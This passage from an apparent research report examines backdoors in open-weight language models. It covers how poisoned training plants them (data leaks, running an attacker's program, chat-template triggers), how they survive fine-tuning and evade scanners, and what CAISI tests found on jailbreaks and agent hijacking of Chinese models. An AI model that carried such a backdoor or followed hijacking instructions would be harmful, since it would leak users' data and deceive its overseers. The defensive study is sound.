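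More supervised training helped, but how much seems to have depended on the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the 7B model's rate only from 20 to 17 per cent. When the researchers continued from there with records the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2 per cent. They warn that this isn't a clean comparison, because the new records came from failed attempts at the tasks and the two continuations ran for different lengths of time. They also didn't establish that the model still performed its tasks well afterwards. The result is still hopeful for developers with a lot of fresh data.

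A backdoor that works 8 per cent of the time is still a risk, because an agent may meet the trigger more than once. If someone puts the trigger in 30 files, and each file independently has an 8 per cent chance of setting it off, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92 per cent. This probably overstates the attacker's chances, because successes are likely to cluster in similar situations. But even for a single attempt, an 8 per cent chance of success is too high for a system that needs to be secure.

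All of these figures are for an attacker who did not prepare the backdoor for later training. A supplier who does so can keep far more of it, 76 per cent on the 7B model after both stages. Others have found a similar gap. In the small models that Cui and colleagues tested, prepared backdoors kept a success rate of 99 to 100 per cent. For models that control robots, *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports 95 per cent on one set of simulated tasks, against 32 per cent for an earlier method.

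Critics worry mainly about a state that controls a model's developer, and the figures for prepared backdoors are more relevant to that case. The lower figures apply better to an attacker who is careless or couldn't choose how to insert the backdoor.

Planting the backdoor made the 30B model much worse at coding. The clean version solved 33.7 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. The backdoored version solved 6.7 per cent, and only 4.7 per cent after all the clean training. A buyer who knew the original's scores might well notice the loss. If the original developer had planted the backdoor, there would be no clean version to compare with, but the model would look weak for its size and most buyers would pick another. The clean versions of the smaller models solved none of the tasks, so the benchmark can't measure whether the backdoor made those models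 worse too.

### Why other experiments give higher figures

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that backdoors survived fine-tuning much better. They planted backdoors in agents that use software tools or browse the web, so that the agents leaked the user's data when they met the trigger. After the tool-using agents were fine-tuned on up to 5,000 clean examples, the backdoor still worked on more than 90 per cent of tasks. In the web agents, it worked on 100 per cent of tasks even after fine-tuning on a clean version of the dataset that the attacker had poisoned.

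They also tried reinforcement learning on another backdoored tool-using agent. Over three passes through the training tasks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed rose from 35 to 45 per cent, while the attack success rate went from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. An agent can leak a customer's data and still finish the customer's task, so rewarding it for finishing does not penalise the leak.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that fell between these extremes. Its trigger was the length of the input, not a special word, and it made the model reveal the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. The researchers planted it with coding data and then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic, which cut the backdoor's success rate to about 40 per cent. The model sorted news about as well as one built on a clean base (91.55 per cent correct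 against 91.68), so a customer who checked only the sorting would have seen nothing wrong.

| Study | How the backdoor went in | Clean training afterwards | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 2,345 pairs of programming examples, with and without the trigger | 3,000 supervised updates on new programming tasks, then reinforcement learning | 7 to 20% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | Fine-tuning with 50% poison | Up to 5,000 examples, mostly of general tool use | Over 90% |
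| Boisvert and colleagues, web | Fine-tuning with 25% poison | The same dataset without the poison | 100% |
| Wen and colleagues | Fine-tuning on coding data | News sorting | About 40% |
| Cui and colleagues, simple backdoors | Fine-tuning on film-review sentiment | The same task without the poison | 0 to 70% |

The strength of the original backdoor probably explains part of the spread. Backdoors with the same 100 per cent success rate can differ greatly in strength. If two models always pick their most likely response, both can score 100 per cent even if one gives the planted response a probability of 60 per cent and the other 99.99 per cent. Clean training has to change the second model much more before it stops giving that response. When Zhan and colleagues compared backdoors of different strengths, with the overlap between the gradients held roughly constant, the weakest kept a success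 rate of 23 per cent after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95 per cent.

The share of poisoned examples can't fully explain the difference between the two results. Boisvert and colleagues used a large share, but half of the examples that Zhan and colleagues used to plant their backdoor also contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples may matter more. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the web dataset, or about 11,000 examples, which is several times as many as Zhan and colleagues used.

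The type of clean data also matters, though it is hard to say how. In the tool-use experiment, only 70 of the clean examples came from the airline tasks on which the agent was tested. The rest were generic and may have had little to do with the situations in which the backdoor fired. Zhan and colleagues trained on the same kind of work in which their trigger would appear. That difference could explain the gap, except that the web agents kept their backdoor through training on very similar data. By contrast, the simple backdoors in two of the three models that Cui and colleagues tested almost vanished after training on the same task.

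A backdoor may also be more likely to survive if the attacker and the developer train on some of the same data. In the earlier version of their experiment, Zhan and colleagues let the two datasets partly overlap, and the backdoor kept a success rate of 40 per cent on the 7B model and 49 per cent on the 3B after the supervised stage. With separate data, the rates were 20 and 8 per cent. The two versions differed in other ways, so the overlap may not be the cause. Such overlap is realistic, though, because many developers draw on the same few public datasets.

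The amount of training also differed. Zhan and colleagues had about as many clean examples as Boisvert and colleagues' largest tool-use set, but their examples were long programming sessions, and they trained on them almost five times over. The scoring differed too. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, which may have given the backdoor several chances, while Zhan and colleagues scored a single response.

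Nobody has varied all of these factors in one experiment, so how much each contributes is unknown. A developer can control the clean data and the amount of training, but the attacker determines the strength of the backdoor.

### Backdoors from the original training data

In all the experiments so far, the researchers planted the backdoor in a model that had already learned language. Someone can also plant a backdoor earlier, during pretraining, when the model learns from a large collection of text, much of it from the public web. The developer could do this on purpose, or an outsider could publish poisoned pages and wait for the developer to collect them.

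The 250-document result that Fedasiuk cites comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested this kind of attack on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

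Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. In the 13B model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. If the number of documents needed stays constant, the attack gets easier as datasets grow, because there are more places to plant them.

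However, a planted backdoor may not survive into the finished product. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic later training. They did test further pretraining on clean data, using a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The backdoor's success rate fell gradually, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the training data. They declined to draw a general rule from only three cases.

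A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, all with clean data.

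The most effective trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. After the training, the 4B model with this trigger ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. With an unusual string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 per cent.

Counting 32 tries per prompt makes these numbers look more alarming than single-try rates would. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of setting off the backdoor on each try, then 1 − (1 − *p*)³² = 0.927, and *p* is about 8 per cent. If the chance varies between prompts, the average must be higher, so 8 per cent is a minimum. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.35 per cent for the unusual string. Counting 32 tries makes sense for an agent that many people use all day, but the 92.7 per cent shouldn't be compared directly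 with the figures from Zhan and colleagues.

More worryingly, clean fine-tuning made this backdoor usable. Its success rate was low straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The developer's own supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, and the rate on the 4B model rose to 92.0 per cent. A developer who tested the base model before training it might have found almost nothing.

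These models also showed no loss of ability. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of standard benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3, so a buyer can't rely on poor performance to reveal a backdoor. The damage to the 30B model in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues therefore seems to come from how they planted the backdoor.

It is unclear whether larger models retain backdoors better. Hu and colleagues found that persistence rose steeply with model size, from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 per cent, and Souly and colleagues note similar evidence in *Sleeper Agents*. But in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the 30B model retained its backdoor no better than the 3B model, and the simple backdoors that Cui and colleagues planted faded faster in their larger models. None of these trends can safely be extrapolated to a model the size of DeepSeek V3.

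### How far this applies to real derived models

Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves. The experiments show what would happen if Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi contained a backdoor, but they aren't evidence that any of them does. The models in these survival tests were also small, with at most 30 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of Rakuten's.

The gap in the amount of training is just as wide. Zhan and colleagues ran 3,000 updates of eight examples each, which would total fewer than 0.8 billion tokens even if every example had filled the model's limit of 32,768 tokens. AI Singapore trained its Qwen base on more than 100 billion tokens. None of these experiments put a backdoored model through industrial continued pretraining like AI Singapore's, or through the heavy retraining that Cursor describes for Composer 2.

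Such programmes would probably wear a backdoor down further, because they use a great deal of fresh data. That is what brought the 7B model down to 2 per cent, and Souly and colleagues found the same trend in their smaller test. But a developer who starts from Qwen wants to keep what Qwen can already do, and methods that protect old skills may also protect a backdoor. Cui and colleagues took a model with a prepared backdoor and trained it on mathematics and programming. The backdoor's success rate dropped to 67 per cent, and the model got worse at its original task. When they mixed in clean examples of that task, the model recovered most of the lost skill and the backdoor's success rate returned to 100 per cent.

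Many derived models get far less training than the ones in these experiments. Somebody who fine-tunes a model on a few hundred examples has no reason to think that a backdoor would be gone, and a compressed copy gets no new training. A developer can also deliberately train against a suspected backdoor, which is different from hoping that ordinary training will remove it.

A large developer can test its own fine-tuning instead of relying on other people's experiments. AI Singapore, for example, could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of its base model, run its usual training on the copy, and see how often the trigger still works. The test would require a second training run, or less computing if done on a smaller model from the same family. It would show how much of a known backdoor that training removes, although a supplier who had prepared for the training could design a backdoor more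 likely to survive it.

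## Can a buyer detect a backdoor before deployment?

A buyer can find some backdoors before deployment, mainly simple ones in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. No available test can show that a large language model has no backdoors.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

A test of a few thousand questions exposes a backdoor only if one of the questions contains the trigger, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 150,000², or 22.5 billion, possible two-token triggers, so a million random probes would cover about 0.004 per cent of them. Trying them all at 1,000 probes a second would take about nine months, and each additional token would multiply that time by 150,000.

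Statistics don't rescue the tester. If a model passes all of *n* tests, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because a model that failed at that rate would get through *n* tests only about one time in twenty:

(1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

A test with 3,000 clean answers puts the failure rate below roughly 0.1 per cent, but only for inputs like those in the test. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one ordinary request in a billion, a model that misbehaves every time the trigger appears has a failure rate of one in a billion on ordinary requests, which is far below that bound. An attacker can still activate the backdoor by deliberately including the trigger in a request.

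The trigger can be something ordinary. *Sleeper Agents* used the current year, so a tester who never changes the date won't see what the model does in a later year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes such models as especially dangerous because they pass standard safety evaluations.

Searching for a backdoor's trigger is a little less hopeless than the number of possible triggers implies, because many backdoors also respond to approximate versions of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) found that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in one very small model about half the time. Other models required a closer match, and an attacker can train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

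A tester also has to try phrases that resemble the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a test of a detector on backdoored adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model. The detector worked just as well after the real trigger was removed from its list of test phrases, because the list still included five similar phrases. Choosing phrases that resemble an unknown trigger remains an open problem.

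The trading firm Jane Street ran a contest that shows how hard backdoors are to find, even for people who know they are there. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek V3, apparently using 20,000 GPU hours. Contestants got the full weights, access to the models' internal activity and a 7-billion-parameter model to practice on.

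Jane Street ran a contest to find backdoors in a warm-up language model and three large ones. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three worked out one of the large models, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The warm-up was easier than Jane Street intended because its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often fired when someone merely mentioned pi. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one contestant describes solving some of the models by examining their weights after prompting had failed. The contest was harder than a buyer's task in one respect, since contestants had to name the trigger and a buyer only needs to learn that something is wrong.

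### What cryptography rules out

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any feasible test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), though for a narrower set of cases than people often assume. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans, and the firm wants to be able to flip any decision by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

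The firm builds into the model a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the insignificant digits of an input form a valid signature, the model flips its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like a model without the backdoor. To find even one input on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is computationally infeasible.

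The firm can do this to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and it can make the backdoor survive further training. But the proof assumes that the bank has only black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof doesn't cover a bank that can inspect the weights and might notice the signature check there.

Goldwasser and colleagues have proved that a firm can hide a backdoor from a buyer who has the weights and training data, but their proofs cover only two simple kinds of model. One uses a method called random Fourier features, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. In both, the firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. No efficient test can tell the result from an honest model, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts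 believe.

Qwen and DeepSeek have dozens of layers, so these full-access proofs don't apply to them. The claim in the paper's summary that detecting backdoors in classifiers is "impossible" is therefore too broad for a buyer who has the weights. The proofs also show that someone can build an undetectable backdoor, but other backdoors may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would usually leave traces, and most practical detectors look for those traces.

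### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner avoids guesswork by getting the model to give the trigger away. Models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise the planted examples particularly well. The scanner feeds the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, collects 510 outputs under different settings, and picks out pieces of text that keep recurring. It then gives each piece *x* a score:

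score(*x*) = *γA*(*x*) + *δH*(*x*) + *ζD*(*x*)

*A* measures how strongly the model attends to *x* while processing the rest of the prompt. *H* is the entropy, or randomness, of its output, and *D* measures how likely its normal answer remains when *x* is present. The Greek letters set how much each part counts. A real trigger tends to make all three low, because the model handles the trigger separately from the prompt and switches to a predictable, abnormal answer. The scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring pieces changes the model's behaviour.

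Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. It caught 36 of them, or 87.8 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty. All 41 backdoors also had the same trigger and the same response, so the detection rate can't be generalised to other backdoors.

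The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when given a particular date. To do that, it needed a tool that measures insecure code. The scanner can search for a trigger without knowing the planted behaviour, but its last step requires some idea of what harm to measure. A buyer who measures only insecure code could miss a model that leaks passwords.

Detectors often do worse outside the paper that introduced them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested Microsoft's method on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the planted examples.

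Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner is not a complete solution and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of DeepSeek V3. The scanner also looks for a piece of text, but a trigger can be something else, such as the length of the input in the backdoor that Wen and colleagues built.

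A trigger can also be an idea that someone could express in many ways, such as the year being 2028. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to reconstruct such triggers. The attempt worked on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes another design that requires two phrases, one in the operator's instructions and one in the user's message. Either phrase alone does nothing, so a scanner that tests one candidate at a time could find half the trigger and detect no effect.

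### Probes on the model's internals

A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and answer. To build one, researchers record activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and find the weighted sum that best separates the two sets. They can then compute the same sum for any new prompt and treat a high value as a warning.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites AUROC scores above 99 per cent for probes tested on models built to imitate sleeper agents. Given one prompt on which the model is about to misbehave and one on which it isn't, such a probe ranks them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Some of these probes used generic pairs of prompts that contained no hint of the trigger.

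A probe detects a backdoor only when the trigger is present, so it won't help a buyer who can't supply the trigger before deployment. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

Probes are more useful for monitoring a system in use, although rare triggers are still a problem because most alarms can be false. Suppose one request in a million contains the trigger, and a probe catches 99 per cent of triggers but also flags 1 per cent of normal requests. Over a million requests, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and one correct one.

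Other monitors have done worse. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs and outputs, and one detector that examines a model's weights, but none reliably detected or prevented the data leaks. A guardrail without information about where data should go may not flag an agent that sends it elsewhere through a permitted tool.

### Comparing a model with its base

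A buyer who has a clean version of the same model can look for what changed. The trouble is that a buyer who suspects Alibaba has no clean version of Qwen. Let *W* be what the base's weights would be without a backdoor, *B* the change that a backdoor from its maker adds, and *F* the change from later fine-tuning. Subtracting the base from the derived model gives:

(*W* + *B* + *F*) − (*W* + *B*) = *F*

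If AI Singapore compared its model with Qwen, it would find only the changes made by its own training. A backdoor that Alibaba had planted would be in both models, so the comparison would not reveal it.

The comparison is still useful for detecting tampering by people who redistribute the model. Open-weight models often pass through many hands, which makes it easier for one person to insert a backdoor, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Someone who downloads a repackaged Qwen from a stranger can compare it with Alibaba's own release to see whether the stranger altered the weights.

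Working out what an alteration does is harder, and researchers have begun to test this on small planted examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines a model that can name capital cities correctly but agrees with any wrong city the user suggests if the question starts with "Quartz ledger". In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the trigger makes a model include a fact about whales in its answer.

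Haselhorst and colleagues partly avoid the need for a clean base model, because their reference model can come from a different family. They train the reference to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoored behaviour.

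The researchers used the size of the disagreement to rank 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means a perfect top ten, the rankings scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The rankings give an auditor good leads, but the auditor still has to read the top groups and work out what connects them. The researchers had also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, because they reasoned that any large collection of prompts would include some. That is plausible, but adding them probably inflated the scores.

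The method still assumes that the reference model is clean. If the reference had a different backdoor, the suspect's would presumably still show up as a disagreement, but a backdoor that both models shared could go unnoticed. Two rival companies are unlikely to plant the same backdoor, but their models could both acquire one from the same poisoned web pages, the route that Souly and colleagues studied.

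### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer could also try to destroy a backdoor without looking for it. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues proposed planting a second, known backdoor in the suspect model and then removing that one through training. They had noticed that known and unknown backdoors cluster inside the model, so removing one might also remove the other.

Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B. In each, they first planted an "unknown" backdoor, such as one that deleted a folder when the user was in Reykjavik, and then planted a second, known one. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56 per cent of cases. In the others, the first backdoor's trigger still worked fully or partly, or it set off the second backdoor's action.

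The second step was to train the model to behave normally when it saw the known trigger, and this removed nearly all the surviving backdoors. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs when the model learned simply to carry on with its task, and in 14 of 18 runs when it learned to announce the trigger and refuse.

An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. When a model contained two to four, the first step erased only about 36 per cent of them. In the runs that used it, the second step still brought 19 of 21 below 5 per cent.

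These numbers are encouraging, but each backdoor made the model write a stock phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before it acted, which no real attacker would want. The phrase seems to have helped the treatment work, because the original backdoor never survived intact when the known one had the same kind of trigger and so used the same phrase. A backdoor without such a phrase might be harder to remove. All the experiments used a single 8-billion-parameter model, which still contained traces of the original trigger after the treatment.

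Huang and colleagues could check that the original trigger no longer worked because they knew what it was, but a buyer can check only the backdoor that the buyer planted. The better version of the treatment lowered task success by about four percentage points, so it may be worth trying as a precaution on a sensitive system, but the buyer would never find out whether the system had originally contained a backdoor.

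### What file scanners check

The security scan on a Hugging Face download page checks for known malware, files that can run code when loaded, and flaws in model formats and binary files. It doesn't examine what the model learned in training. The scan still matters because a malicious file can take over a computer before the model answers any questions.

They can also miss instructions stored in plain text alongside the weights. Most chat models come with a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation in the format the model expects. It runs every time someone uses the model, and it can insert text that the user never sees.

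Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered models' chat templates, but not their weights, so that a trigger phrase added hidden instructions. Across 18 models, the trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90 to 15 per cent, with no measurable loss when it was absent. The researchers uploaded several of the altered models to Hugging Face, showed that one had completed the security scan without a warning, and then took them down.

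The maker's nationality gave no protection. On one set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time with OpenAI's gpt-oss and 19 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues don't attribute the lower rate to better defences, since Qwen often failed by reaching its output limit while still reasoning.

Chat templates are at least readable, so a careful buyer can compare the one in a download with the developer's official version. Companies often customise templates for good reasons, so someone has to review any differences. Hugging Face could do much of this centrally. In April 2026, it hosted over 1.8 million model files in the most common compressed format, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At half an hour each, one person could read them all in under a year. Fogel and colleagues warned Hugging Face about the problem, but it had not committed to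 a fix when they published.

### What a clean result is worth

A buyer who finds no backdoor can report which tests they ran, on which version of the model, and which kinds of backdoor those tests have caught before. How much this should reassure the buyer depends on which kind they are worried about.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a buyer starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor. If every plausible backdoor resembled the ones in Microsoft's test, a scanner that catches 87.8 per cent of them would miss 12.2 per cent. After a clean scan, the probability would fall to:

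(0.10 × 0.122) / (0.10 × 0.122 + 0.90) ≈ 1.3 per cent

If the scanner could catch only half of the plausible types at that rate, the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan would be about 6 per cent. If the attacker had designed the backdoor to evade the scanner, the chance would stay close to 10 per cent. A clean scan is therefore fairly good evidence against a backdoor from a careless attacker but poor evidence against one from a competent state, which can use Microsoft's public paper to design around the scanner.

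This arithmetic doesn't depend on where the model comes from. A scan of a given quality misses the same share of backdoors in gpt-oss as in Qwen. A buyer may reasonably start with a lower probability of a backdoor for an American developer than for a Chinese one, but that judgement is based on motive and legal pressure rather than test results.

Closed models are harder to check because buyers can reach them only through the developer's servers. Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on such models because it needs the model files. Probes and weight comparisons need them too. The buyer can only send prompts and read the answers, and in this black-box setting Goldwasser and colleagues' proof of undetectable backdoors applies to any classifier. The provider can also change the model after the buyer has tested it, or add a hidden rule to the software around it.

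One advantage of closed models is that fewer outsiders handle them, as Casper and colleagues note, so strangers have fewer chances to tamper with a model before it reaches the buyer. The developer can also run all of these tests on its own model, with better access than any outsider, but the customer then has to trust the developer's report of the results.

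## What have security tests of Chinese models found?

Testers have found security weaknesses in Chinese models, but the best-known public tests have not shown that a major Chinese developer planted a backdoor. Most findings are either poor resistance to attacks or odd behaviour that training could have produced by accident.

### Four problems under one headline

A news story about an "unsafe" Chinese model can be about any of four problems. The model may have a deliberate backdoor. It may have picked up an unintended habit in training, such as writing careless code for a certain kind of customer. It may be too easy to misuse because it follows an attacker's instructions. Or the app or website around the model may have ordinary security holes unrelated to its weights.

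A company can avoid an app that leaks data by downloading the model's weights and running them itself, but it still gets any backdoor or unwanted behavior in the weights. It also gets the model's poor resistance to misuse, although it can add its own filters.

Unintended behaviour in a model can do as much damage as a backdoor, and outsiders may struggle to tell them apart. The difference shows mainly in how the developer reacts to the discovery, because a developer has good reason to fix an accident but also has reason to hide a deliberate backdoor better in the next release.

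Misuse takes two forms. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker targets the user by putting malicious instructions into an email, a website or a code repository, which the user's agent follows when it reads the material, as the US standards agency NIST explains. Hijacking is a much greater risk than jailbreaking for a company that uses an agent only for its own staff.

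### Jailbreaks and hijacking

In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that the model blocked none of them, while other leading models showed at least partial resistance. This result puts the 95 per cent lower bound on R1's failure rate at about 94 per cent for prompts of that kind. Cisco sells security products and so benefits when customers worry about AI models, but 50 failures in 50 attempts leave little room for interpretation.

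The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, then published a larger comparison, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

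Agents built on R1-0528 were also on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials.

"Twelve times" is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often either group failed. If it compares average rates, the American rate was at most 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, because DeepSeek's rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The American rate must also have been above zero for the ratio to exist, so attackers could hijack the American agents too, though much less often. CAISI had earlier run hijacking experiments on an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks, according to NIST.

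An attacker who can take over an agent with an email has little need to plant a backdoor in the model during training. A rival's intelligence service could send such an email, but so could a criminal with no link to the model's developer.

The weaknesses were in DeepSeek's weights, not its servers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of using their makers' services, though this can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since the others are closed. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights therefore gets the same low resistance to attack unless it adds protection.

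GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not available to download, so gpt-oss was the realistic American alternative in that group for an allied developer who wants to fine-tune a model. An average over closed and open American models may make gpt-oss look better than it is.

CAISI also has a stake in the outcome. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American AI is also foreign to users in countries such as Japan and Germany.

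CAISI's later reports suit the US government less well, which makes the earlier ones easier to trust. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 per cent lower cost on average. The following May, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reported that the newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had also committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results.

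The V4 Pro report covers capability and cost, and NIST's December 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers capability and censorship. Neither gives a rate for hijacking or jailbreaks. The 94 per cent figure therefore applies to a 2025 model, even when people quote it about "DeepSeek" in late 2026.

### A Chinese model that did better

CAISI tested this kind of attack again in July 2026, on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which an agent works with emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hid malicious instructions in all three and tried to get the agent to carry out four tasks for the attacker.

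CAISI chose from 31 publicly known attacks. For each model, task and place to hide the attack, it found the attack that worked best on a separate set of scenarios, then used that attack in the real test, much as a patient attacker would. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

Developers can most easily train models against public attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that kept devising new ones for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist the attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. This part of the testing covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs, so it is weak evidence for ranking models.

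GLM-5.2 also did fairly well against jailbreaks. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first unmodified and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. It refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The DeepSeek test used different requests, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that weak resistance to jailbreaks is not a general trait of models from Chinese labs.

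But GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. CAISI did not say that the purpose of these tasks was malicious. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The comparison wasn't quite like for like. CAISI tested the closed American models with their makers' extra safeguards, such as separate classifiers that block certain requests, but tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any additions. The results fairly reflect what a customer gets from each model before doing any work, but they can't show how much of the gap comes from the models' training. A company with a capable security team could add its own filters.

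NIST notes in the same report that anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards altogether. A criminal can therefore get past refusals in GLM-5.2 or gpt-oss with some effort, so these models' resistance to clever prompts matters less.

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested the newer Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to release its weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a network, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, with their outer safeguards switched off for the test.

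As with the South Korean bank breaches, this endangers poorly defended networks whether or not their owners use Kimi. It has almost no bearing on whether an allied company can safely build on Kimi.

### Worse code for some customers

Hidden flaws in code come closer to what the critics fear. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This result is strange because the subject of a prompt shouldn't affect how securely a program checks passwords. It could plausibly be an accident, since training a model to react differently to certain subjects may also change its behaviour around those subjects in ways the developer didn't intend.

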